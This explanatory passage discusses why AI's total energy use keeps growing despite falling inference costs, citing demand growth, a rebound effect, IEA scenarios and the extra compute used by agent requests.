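Algorithmic progress reduces the energy needed for a given task, but so far it has not reduced AI's total energy use. Epoch AI reports that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. AI's power use kept growing over roughly the same period. Ostrovsky attributes this growth to larger models and rising demand, with ChatGPT going from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1 billion in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold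 a year.

Using less energy per task can lower or raise total energy use, depending on how many more tasks people run as a result. If the energy per task halves and people run three times as many tasks, total use rises by half. The figures above do not isolate this response, because AI became more capable at the same time as it became cheaper, and many new users came for the capability. The IEA leaves the question open, and its four scenarios include one with much higher demand and one with much faster efficiency gains.

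The spread of agents suggests that demand for computation can grow faster than chip efficiency for some time. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes how an agent turns one request into many model calls, searches and checks. According to estimates collected by Our World in Data, an agent request with reasoning uses about 170 times as much energy as an ordinary ChatGPT question. If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, it would take about 15 years to offset that difference through better chips alone.
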